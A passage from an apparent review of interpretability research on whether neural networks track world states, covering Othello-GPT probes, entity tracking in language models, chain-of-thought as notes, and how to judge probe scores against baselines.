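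Karvonen suggests that random openings look like weak players' moves, so the network predicts weak moves more often. It could play better, but its training rewarded it for predicting the players' moves.

### Is it a board or a collection of local rules?

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, consider an objection to these results. A classifier could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model that has no variable for them, and nobody would conclude that the model understands them. They answer that a linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, that the probe directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, and that editing the board representation changes the predicted moves. The edits are the most convincing evidence. The spatial pattern is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues saw a jumbled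 version of it even in probes trained on an untrained network.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for more structure. An ordinary linear probe uses 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and state. Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each state, then combines them. It reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters, and edits based on it worked about as well as edits based on the ordinary probe. This suggests that the network represents "mine" in partly similar ways on different squares. The reduction in parameters is modest, however, because each square still needed a vector of about 52 numbers.

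In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues raised a different objection, arguing that Othello-GPT had learned to compute the board with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a particular neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, because a move at A4 may have trapped discs along that line, but it applies only to those squares. When the line contains no trapped discs, the rule can be wrong, and other rules then have to correct it.

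The architecture makes this kind of solution likely. Othello-GPT cannot replay a whole game as a person would, updating the board after each move, because each layer can draw only on what earlier layers have computed for previous moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take about 60 layers, and the network has eight.

Singh and colleagues measured how much of the network such rules explain. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict the neuron's activation. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced the neurons that were predicted well with their trees' outputs, the network's predictions stayed largely intact, but removing those neurons made its predictions much worse.

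The researchers also switched off the neurons for a single pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. Outside the central squares, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the network still gave the move some probability in most cases, so it must have other ways of finding the move.

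These findings do not count against the claim that the network represents the board state. Many of the rules in the later layers take the state of particular squares as input, and in the editing experiments, changing that state changed the predictions. A set of local rules that reliably produces the correct board meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, which does not depend on how elegantly the network computes the state.

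They do count against the stronger claim in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) that Othello-GPT learned a hidden model of the game's rules as well as the board. A person can state the trapping rule once and apply it anywhere, whereas the network seems to have learned many versions of it for different places. A version for an uncommon pattern could be wrong while the others work, and average accuracy would barely drop. On the shared drive, an agent might recognise backups with a separate rule for each type of folder and have no rule for a new type.

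### Several rule sets in one network

Othello-GPT was trained on only one game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained similar networks on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move that traps a long line of discs flips only the two at the ends. In another, trapped discs disappear. The same list of moves can produce different boards, depending on the game.

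The networks largely shared one internal board across games. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the internal board for a variant almost as effectively as the variant's own probe. Chawla and colleagues also scrambled the names of the squares in another version of Othello. After a single rotation at each layer, the directions for the scrambled and ordinary versions were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Random directions treated the same way reached 0.68.

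The network trained on both ordinary Othello and the two-disc variant uses a small circuit in its middle layers to tell the games apart. Part of the circuit responds to squares whose contents differ between the games. Chawla and colleagues edited this circuit while the network processed lists of moves legal in both games, and measured the probability it gave to next moves legal in only one. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of this probability before the edit. Editing the circuit could raise that share to 68% or reduce it to 1%.

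Removing the circuit had little effect on overall performance. The probability assigned to legal moves fell from 99.9% to 96.4%, but the probability assigned to moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. A test that rarely includes conflicts between the rules would hardly detect the missing circuit.

The variant with disappearing discs gave a different result. Its games almost never look like ordinary Othello for more than a dozen moves, so the network had little need to represent both possible boards. On long lists of moves that were legal in both games, a probe recovered the ordinary board with 99% accuracy and the variant's board with only 67%. This fits the theoretical result that agents need to remember only the distinctions their tasks test. An agent trained mostly on tidy drives might likewise fail to represent that a temporary folder could contain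 something valuable.

### Signs of a broken rule

A board representation shows the current position, but not necessarily which changes the rules allow. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied whether Othello-GPT's activations also reflect the rules. They first had the network generate 1,000 games by sampling moves from its own probabilities, and 885 of the games were legal throughout.

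They also examined how the network's board changes after a move. In 1,000 positions, they compared a move that flipped exactly one disc with another legal move that left that disc alone. The probe's log-odds that the disc was "mine" rather than "theirs" differed by about 14 between the two moves, a factor of more than a million in the odds. The network therefore updates its board according to the moves it receives. This is still less than a transition model, because the update comes only after the move.

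Cao and colleagues then replaced single moves in real games with illegal ones and trained a linear probe on the activations at that move. Given one legal and one illegal move, the probe rated the illegal one more suspicious 94% of the time. A second probe, which also had to identify the broken rule, was 78% accurate. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, although these are the simplest violation to define.

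These probes need labelled examples of violations, which a researcher may not have outside a game. Cao and colleagues therefore also tried a detector that uses only legal games. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, and flags changes that are unusually small compared with legal games at the same stage. It rated an illegal move as more suspicious than a legal one 68% of the time. This rose to 75% when they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses them using a small number of active features. At the threshold they chose, the basic detector flagged 37% of legal moves, which would be too many for practical use. They made no edits to test whether these signals influence what the network does next, so the results show only that the signals can be decoded.

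### From games to instructions

These experiments show that a network trained only to predict moves can develop a representation of the board state and use it. They cannot show that following instructions requires such a representation, because none of these networks receives instructions. Othello-GPT, for example, continues a list of moves, and nobody asks it to win, lose or avoid a corner.

The nearest equivalent on the shared drive is a log of file operations. If the log records that someone copied the report to an archive and later deleted the archive, whether a copy of the report remains depends on the whole history, much as the colour of an Othello disc does. Tracking the copies would similarly help a model trained to predict which later commands succeed. But in Othello this tracking helps at almost every move, while a language model can predict much of its training text without it.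 The moves also determine the Othello board completely, whereas a log may leave out a copy on somebody's laptop.

These findings are even weaker evidence about whether a network follows intent. Karvonen's skill probe shows that a network can encode a fact about the people who produced its input, and a user's wishes are a fact of that general kind. But in the same experiment, the network produced weak moves when the opening looked weak, even though it represented the board accurately and was able to play well.

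## Do language models track the situation a text describes?

Unlike a board game, which has a fixed set of squares and one set of rules, a text can introduce any object or person, and readers often have to infer what has changed. If a chest in a story holds only a key and somebody takes it out, the chest is now empty, even if the word "empty" never appears. Researchers use the term "entity tracking" for keeping such facts up to date. In this section, a world model means a state representation of the facts at a given point in the text.

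Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, trained linear probes on two early language models, BART and T5. In one test, a text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The researchers probed the activations of the words that introduce each beaker. These words come before the instructions, but BART and T5 process their input in both directions, so the activations of early words can reflect later ones. The probe gave the exact contents of about 75% of the beakers after the instructions. Assuming nothing had changed since the start would give 62.7%, and a probe on an untrained network reached 64.9%.

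They also tested whether the models use this information. One text ended with an instruction that emptied beaker 1, and another with an instruction that emptied beaker 2. The researchers copied the activations for beaker 2 from the second text into the first, so that the activations should represent both beakers as empty. The share of next instructions generated by T5 that made sense with both beakers empty rose from 38% to 75%.

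Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed the probe's scores and found that most of the beakers were too easy. Each instruction affects at most two beakers, so 62.7% of those probed still had their original contents. Many others were empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". These trivial cases made up 87.6% of the data. The probe was right on 86.8% of them but on only 3.1% of the rest, where the contents depended on both the starting state and later changes.

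The intervention is open to the same criticism, because it involved only beakers that had just been emptied. However, the low score does not show that T5 cannot track entities, because T5 became almost perfect when Kim and Schuster fine-tuned it on a cleaner task of their own.

In that task, a text lists the objects in each of seven boxes. Up to 12 operations then put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes, and the model completes a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. GPT-3.5 beat a baseline of informed guesses, and it still listed a box's contents exactly in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on that box. Kim and Schuster attributed the difference to training on code, where a program's meaning depends on the current values of its variables.

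### How models tag what belongs where

To answer a question about one box, a model has to keep its contents separate from those of the other boxes. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short passages, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that LLaMA-30B adds a vector, which they called a binding ID, to the activations of each name and each country, and that a name and country that belong together receive matching IDs. The IDs link a name to its country but carry no information about what either one is.

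The activations for France are roughly g(France) + c(0), and those for Thailand are roughly g(Thailand) + c(1), where g gives the vector for the country and c gives the vector for the ID. Alice's activations contain a corresponding vector for ID 0, and Bob's contain one for ID 1. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference c(1) − c(0) by averaging over many passages, then added it to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. With the text unchanged, accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. The model now gave each person the other's city. When the researchers also swapped the IDs on the names, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect.

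*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later connected these tags to the order in which items appear. It identified a small part of the activations that encodes whether an item came first, second and so on, and showed that this part affects which items the model pairs together.

Tracking items by their order works well in a short list but poorly in a long one. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists of 20 clauses such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and the model often picked an item near the right one. Two other signals partly compensate. One carries the word in the question, so a question about Ann leads to the clause containing "Ann", and the other points directly to the answer. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72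 billion parameters.

### Seven boxes

Binding is enough if nothing changes after the first description. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how models handle such changes, mainly in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. In one text, three operations follow the description. They put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2, and then move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1.

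| Box | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | apple | nothing |
| 1 | peach | peach, watch, apple |
| 2 | clock, jar | clock |
| 3 | television | television |
| 4 | brain | brain |
| 5 | book | book |
| 6 | pin | pin |

The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to supply the objects.

A person with a pencil might update the table after every operation. If the model did something similar, its activations at the end of the text should encode the whole right-hand column, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues trained 100 "global" probes, one for each possible object, to predict which box the object was in or that it was absent. They also trained 100 "local" probes to predict only whether an object was in the box the question was about. All the probes used the activations at the final word, "the". For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes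 on CodeLlama stayed below 30% accuracy, where chance is about 12%. The local probes reached nearly 90%, where chance is about 50%. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

The local score is less impressive than it looks, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes. The local probes identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and only 57% of the objects they assigned to it were correct. The contents of that box are also the answer the model is about to give, so a representation of them would fail Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's test for an "emergent" world model.

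Tang and colleagues looked for step-by-step updating in two other places. At the box number in each operation, they probed for the contents of that box so far. For CodeLlama, only 13% of the objects the probes placed in a box were correct. At the final word, they probed for the box's earlier contents as well as its final contents. If the model worked through the operations in order, the earlier contents should be easiest to decode in earlier layers, but they were not. The researchers concluded that the model collects the relevant information in parallel once the question appears.

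The failure of the global probes is evidence against a ready-made summary in a simple form, but not against information spread across the text. The Othello probes for black and white discs also failed, because they used the wrong labels. A language model also doesn't need to store the whole situation in the activations of one word, since later layers can retrieve information from every earlier word, and the description and operations together contain everything needed to fill in the table. CodeLlama was also bad at the task in this setting. Even with empty boxes excluded, it listed the contents exactly in at most 29% of cases.

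Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion with a task that Gemma-2-9B performs perfectly. The text puts a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, swaps the contents of R and S, and asks what is in R. They copied activations between runs on slightly different texts to trace how the answer arises. The model retrieved "sock" from its original place in the description, not from an updated representation of Box R, as we would expect if it had rewritten the situation after the swap. The swap changed only which place the model retrieved from. A set of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads, the components that copy information between words, was enough to give the right answer 89% of the time.

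These models seem to store the starting situation and a list of changes, then work out the current state of a box when asked about it. This is harder when the meaning of an operation depends on the current state. Kim and Schuster included such an operation, an instruction to move the contents of one box to another without naming the objects. GPT-3.5's accuracy on these texts quickly fell towards chance as operations accumulated, and almost all of a fine-tuned T5's errors involved this kind of operation. Requests to an agent often have this form. To carry out "archive everything in the temp folder, then delete the old drafts from the archive", an agent has to keep track of what the first step put in the archive.

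### A tag that removes an object everywhere

CodeLlama handles a put operation much as it handles the original description, by binding the new object to its box. Removal is harder because the model has to leave an object out of its answer even though the text placed it in the box. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks removed objects with what they call a remove tag, which makes those objects less likely to appear in the answer than the others in the text.

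They located the tag with probes that classified each pair of object and box as present, absent or removed. The probes worked on both the object's name in the operation and the box number after it. When the researchers erased the information the probes relied on at the object's name, removed objects reappeared in the model's answers. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The activations therefore encode which box lost the object, but the model makes little use of this when it answers.

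As a result, the tag suppresses the object in every box. This causes no errors in the original task, because each text contains at most one object of each kind, so a jar that has left Box 2 cannot be in any other box. Tang and colleagues realised that the model should go wrong when this is not true. Here is one of their cases:

1. The description puts a pill in Box 0 and a hat in Box 3.
2. The operation is "Remove the hat from Box 0". There is no hat in Box 0, so nothing should change.
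3. The model tags "hat" as removed. The tag that affects its answer does not depend on the box number.
4. The text ends with "Box 3 contains the". The description makes "hat" a likely answer, but the remove tag makes it less likely.
5. If the tag is strong enough, the model leaves out the hat.

CodeLlama made this mistake in 84% of 300 such texts, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Tang and colleagues also tried texts in which two boxes held the same kind of object and an operation removed one of the objects, and texts in which an object left one box and later appeared in another. In the cases that failed, they then erased the remove tag at the single layer where this worked best.

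| Test | Model | Failure rate | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an object from a box that does not contain it | CodeLlama-13B | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Removing one of two identical objects | CodeLlama-13B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Putting a removed object into another box | CodeLlama-13B | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 0.50 |

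The repair is only partial, and in the first test it would still leave CodeLlama with the wrong answer on about 29% of the texts. It works least well for CodeLlama when a removed object comes back, probably because the model also has to get the order of the operations right. The 0.50 figure for Llama-3.1-70B means little, since a 1% failure rate amounts to about three texts.

The first test can also be read another way. Somebody who asks for the hat to be removed from Box 0, when the only hat is in Box 3, may have misremembered the box and want the hat gone. A model that leaves the hat out could be serving that intent, although the repair suggests that the tag is the main cause. The test with two identical objects doesn't have this ambiguity. On the shared drive, the equivalent would be two folders that each contain a file called "report". After deleting one of the files, an agent with this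 flaw might answer that the other folder has no report either.

Most probing studies explain behaviour researchers already know about, but here a finding about model internals predicted errors that the existing test could not reveal, and those errors then appeared. The larger model made fewer of these errors in every test. Tang and colleagues saw signs of an additional, weaker mechanism that does depend on the box but did not identify it.

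### Models that do better than people

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They wrote short stories in which somebody tidies a room, moving up to four objects between places such as a drawer and a bag, and recruited 48 people for comparison. Readers had 40 seconds for each story. Their accuracy at naming an object's final location fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for the most complex ones they saw. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost perfect at every level of complexity.

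Even Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, matched people when it only had to give the correct continuation of a story a higher probability than an incorrect one. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) had compared open-weight models on the boxes task. By contrast, the smallest model that tracked entities robustly there, in Drożdż and Heilbron's summary, had 7 billion parameters and had been trained on 2 trillion tokens of code.

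Much of this difference comes from the tasks. The stories ask where one object is, while the boxes task asks for everything in a container. In Drożdż and Heilbron's example stories, the answer is always the destination in the last sentence that mentions the object. A model could find that sentence and copy the place without following anything else. This is close to the retrieval Tang and colleagues describe. No object in the examples disappears, so a remove tag would rarely matter. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced the objects with invented words, so the models were not relying on where keys or books usually go. But the experiment measured only behaviour, and the high scores could come from either tracking the whole room or finding the last mention of the object.

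Training also makes a difference. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained or fine-tuned models to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. The models learned a method resembling an associative scan, which combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, so eight swaps take only three rounds. The architecture can therefore learn to combine a sequence of changes efficiently. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models don't do this because the operations name the objects, which makes the answer easier to look up.

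The results in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) depend heavily on the probe. Liu used stories in which people carry objects from room to room. When Mary picks up a football and walks to the kitchen, the football moves too, although the sentence about walking doesn't mention it. Liu trained decoders on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B to recover the location of every object after every sentence. A linear probe was right 42.0% of the time.

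A more elaborate decoder reached 98.1%. It predicted where each person was and who held each object, using learned rules to carry these predictions from one sentence to the next. It then applied a fixed rule that a held object is where its holder is and an object nobody holds stays where it was.

Liu then gave the same decoder only the current sentence's input embeddings, the word vectors before any layer of the network has processed them. It scored 98.5%. Each sentence shows what has just changed, and the decoder can do the rest of the tracking itself, so the earlier 98.1% is no evidence that Qwen2.5-7B tracks the story. The linear probe's 42.0% is more informative, and it fits the boxes study's finding that the locations of all the objects are not available in a simple form after each step.

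In real conversations, a model must also work out what people mean. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti et al., 2026) tested models on dialogues where, for example, one person asks whether there are oranges in the garage and the other replies that they left the watermelons there, implying that there are no oranges. It also tested them on versions with small changes that could reverse the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered the original and every altered version correctly for only 49% of the hand-written dialogues.

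This result may reflect ordinary errors rather than a fragile representation of the situation. A model that makes some errors will often get at least one of several versions wrong, and the model's average accuracy hardly changed, at 74% on the originals and 72% on the altered versions. It is more worrying that Llama-3.1-8B was right on 95% of questions whose answer was "no" but 55% of those whose answer was "yes", so part of its score came from a tendency to answer "no".

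### Writing the situation down

In the main boxes experiments, the models had to answer immediately. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, so they can write "Box 1: peach, watch" after the first operation and refer to that line later.

Writing out the steps helps because each new word starts another pass through the network, with everything written so far as input, so the number of layers no longer limits how many updates the model can make in sequence. Tang and colleagues suggest that it also helps by dividing a long text into shorter stretches. The information at the box number about removals, which would give the right answer if the model used it, becomes harder to decode as operations accumulate.

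Writing out even a limited record can help a model. When Tang and colleagues asked CodeLlama to list the contents of all seven boxes instead of one, its accuracy for boxes with two operations rose from 12% to 38%. Llama-3.1-70B, which was already much more accurate, improved only from 74% to 79%. The lists gave the final contents, not the state after each operation, so they are a weaker aid than a full chain of thought.

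A written record can replace much of the model's memory, but the model still has to produce each line. Suppose Box 0 contains a pill, Box 3 contains a jar and another pill, and an operation removes the pill from Box 0. To write "Box 3: jar, pill", the model has to solve the same problem that CodeLlama got wrong 56% of the time. If it writes only "Box 3: jar", later steps will probably repeat the mistake. Even a correct line may not be enough, because the original removal is still in the text. CodeLlama often left out objects that had returned after a removal, so a later mention of the pill might not override the removal tag.

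Each update also requires the model to find the latest version of the record, track which object belongs to which box in that line, and predict what the next operation will do, which takes a small transition model.

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes written steps as external memory, but also cites evidence that models keep updating internal states while writing, and that these states can remain correct when the written steps are noisy or incomplete. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that reasoning takes place mainly in the activations and that the text shows only part of it. If so, the model's next action may not depend on the written record, even when that record is correct. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that values in a chain of thought are not indexed or managed like database entries. Nothing in the text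 automatically replaces an old value with a new one.

Notes can therefore go out of date. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studies this problem by changing the situation after a model has written its notes. Suppose an agent on the shared drive notes that the archive contains a copy of the report, and a colleague then empties the archive. Before deleting the original, the agent has to recognise that emptying the archive made its note false. The notes may also lack the relevant fact. An agent that recorded only file names and dates would have to recognise that copies matter before it would look for them.

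Language models can also carry a state forward without writing it out as text. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained a language model to pass along an internal state as it processed its input. On tasks such as tracking the values of several variables, this model did better than one using a chain of thought when sequences were longer than those in training.

A failed probe is harder to interpret when the model keeps written notes. The activations at the final word may contain nothing about the report's copies because the model recorded that information in a note a few lines earlier and can look it up when needed.

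## How much does a high probe score prove?

As Liu's decoder showed, a probe can score highly even when the network's layers contribute nothing. High scores can mislead for several reasons. A flexible probe can learn the task from its own training examples. An untrained network can pass on enough of its input for a probe to succeed. The input may also reveal the answer, so a simple text classifier would score as well as the probe. The probes in this section test for state representations, not transition models.

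### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that label each word with one of 45 types, such as noun or verb. They also built a control task with the same words and labels, but gave each word in the vocabulary a random label. If "report" gets the label for past-tense verbs, it has that label everywhere in the data. Because these labels don't reflect any fact about language, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

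Suppose a probe on the shared-drive agent predicts whether a file is an only copy with 95% accuracy. The researcher then labels each file name by coin toss and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. If the second probe is 90% accurate on new listings with the same names, selectivity (the gap between the two accuracies) is only 5 points, and the original 95% could come largely from memorising names such as "budget.xlsx". If it is 55% accurate, selectivity is 40 points and memorised names are a poor explanation.

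Hewitt and Liang's probes differed far more in selectivity than in accuracy:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and became much better at memorising. This is a good reason to prefer a small probe when both do equally well.

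Selectivity is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is trivial and unlike language, since a look-up table of the training words solves it with no learned parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when the probes run on an untrained network. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and low selectivity may only mean that the activations make individual words easy to identify.

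High selectivity can mislead too, though the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". When Hewitt and Liang ran their linear probe on an untrained network, its selectivity was 20.6 points and its accuracy was 96.3%, less than a point below its accuracy on the trained network.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network scores well because random weights change the input's form but preserve much of its information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences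 from film reviews, a simple probe could still predict to some extent whether a sentence was favourable, because a word like "awful" affects the activations whatever the weights are.

With enough activations, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) gave untrained networks inputs generated from two hidden numbers. Once a network had about a hundred activations, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly.

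Probes can score much higher on trained networks than on untrained copies, but the gap depends on how the researcher fits the probes. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, a vision model, for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in positions that the predictions explain. The trained network reached 0.88 and an untrained copy 0.33. When they tuned the probe's settings to the data, the untrained copy rose to 0.66, so a carelessly fitted baseline can exaggerate the trained network's advantage.

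Subtracting a baseline can also hide information that the activations do encode. Suppose there are ten files, five of which are the only copy. The file names show whether a file is an only copy for eight of them, and the agent's activations encode this only for the other two. If each probe guesses the rest, a probe on the names gets about nine right and a probe on the activations gets about six. The subtraction gives −30 percentage points, even though the activations contain the information missing from the names.

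In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) avoid this by training one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and activations together. In the example, the combined probe gets all ten right, a gain of 10 points. They also applied the method to the language model RoBERTa, where information about word types had seemed to fade in later layers. They found that only the part already available from the isolated word faded, while the part that depends on context lasted into deeper layers.

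### Floor, ceiling and headroom

*How High Is 0.6?* compares a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the best score that ordinary classifiers can reach from simple features of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

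U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe predicts whether a file is the only copy with 80% accuracy. If the best possible accuracy is 70% from file names alone and 90% from the full listing, then U = (0.80 − 0.70)/(0.90 − 0.70) = 0.5. If file names alone allow 79% accuracy, the same probe accuracy gives a U of only 0.09.

Headroom shrinks when the floor rises or the ceiling falls. If a nightly backup copies everything outside one folder, the folder's name is enough to tell whether a file is backed up, so the floor rises to the ceiling. If the listing contains no trace of what is stored elsewhere, the ceiling falls to the floor. In neither case could any probe score show that the agent had worked something out. The floor and ceiling can also move under distribution shift, so a falling score need not mean a worse representation.

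In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, the paper used three increasingly informative sets of features, none of which involves flipping a disc:

| Features available to the floor | Floor, black/white/empty | U, linear probe | Floor, mine/theirs/empty | U, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the square and move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
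| Also, whether one of the last four moves was there | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Also, who placed a disc there and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black, white and empty squares scored 0.74. That is above the 0.46 from always guessing the most common answer but below the richest floor of 0.80, so U = (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −0.30. Remembering who placed each disc and ignoring every flip would score higher than the probe, so 0.74 doesn't show that the network tracks the board. The probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81. The unrounded scores give the 92% mentioned earlier.

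Conditional probing also supports this, since adding the activations to the richest features changed linear accuracy by −0.001 for black and white labels and by +0.18 for mine and theirs. The evidence that Othello-GPT computes flips therefore comes mainly from the mine and theirs labels. The nonlinear probe for black and white, which recovered 45% of the headroom in this re-analysis, provides weaker evidence.

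The choice of floor can determine the conclusion, as the black and white column shows. A researcher who wants a positive result could pick weak features for the floor. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore recommends choosing the features before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several floors when no single choice is obviously right.

### Places and true statements

The same paper re-examined well-known probes of language models. It set the ceiling to 1 for these probes because nobody can calculate how well a place's name could predict its location. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive U, but a floor that is too low raises it, so the values are approximate.

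In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents the locations of named places and the dates of people and events. The baseline predicts these locations and dates from the two- to four-letter sequences in each name.

| Target | Floor (R²) | Llama-2-7B probe | Llama-2-70B probe | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
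| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling is surprisingly informative about world geography, perhaps because a place whose name ends in "-grad" is probably in eastern Europe. But the probes recovered most of the headroom, so the claim about world coordinates largely stands. In New York, many of the names contain a borough or a number, and the larger model's score is within the margin of error of the floor. These scores are therefore no evidence that Llama-2 has a map of New York, though it might still have one.

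Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true. A text classifier reached 97% to 99% on their statements comparing two numbers, so a high score from a probe trained and tested on those statements is little evidence for this. Their better evidence is that probes trained on the number statements also correctly judged 97% of statements about a different subject, Spanish–English translations, in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. A text classifier trained the same way got 49%, which is chance, so their claim holds at least for that kind of transfer.

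### Does the model know its user?

In 2024 Chen and colleagues reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B. They took this as evidence that the model builds an internal model of its user. Some of their probes ran after a prompt that asked the model about the user, and others ran at the end of the user's own message. *How High Is 0.6?* compared both with a classifier that sees only the words of the conversation:

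| Attribute | Text classifier | Probe after a question about the user | Probe at the end of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Chen and colleagues used conversations that language models wrote while playing users with a given attribute. The models put strong clues to the attribute in the text, so the text classifier does as well as the probes. No probe could have beaten the classifier by more than 8 points, too little to stand out.

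This result matters for intent because what a person wants often depends on who they are. Somebody who asks for help choosing a pension may need different advice at 25 than at 64, and an assistant that represents the user's age could fill in what the request leaves out. But a user who mentions grandchildren has put a clue to their age in the text, and a probe can find that clue in any activations that preserve the words. The probe would score about the same whether or not the model had also inferred the user's age.

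The question therefore remains open. Settling it would take conversations in which the user's attributes are hard to predict from wording but possible to infer. For example, a user might mention watching the first Moon landing at school. That clue would probably be absent from the few thousand conversations used to train a classifier, but a language model could infer the user's approximate age from it. Conversations with no clues wouldn't help, because no probe could be expected to score above chance on them.

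### Testing a probe in a new context

The truth probes show why transfer to a new context is a stronger test than accuracy on held-out examples. Held-out examples usually share the training data's quirks of wording and subject, and a new context removes many of those quirks.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for when a probe will transfer. On the shared drive, take the average activations for Word documents that are only copies and subtract the average for Word documents with backups. This gives a direction for "only copy" among Word documents. Do the same for spreadsheets. The alignment α is the cosine similarity of the two directions: 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A probe that uses the Word direction on spreadsheets makes errors at a rate of roughly

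error ≈ Φ(−α × d / 2σ)

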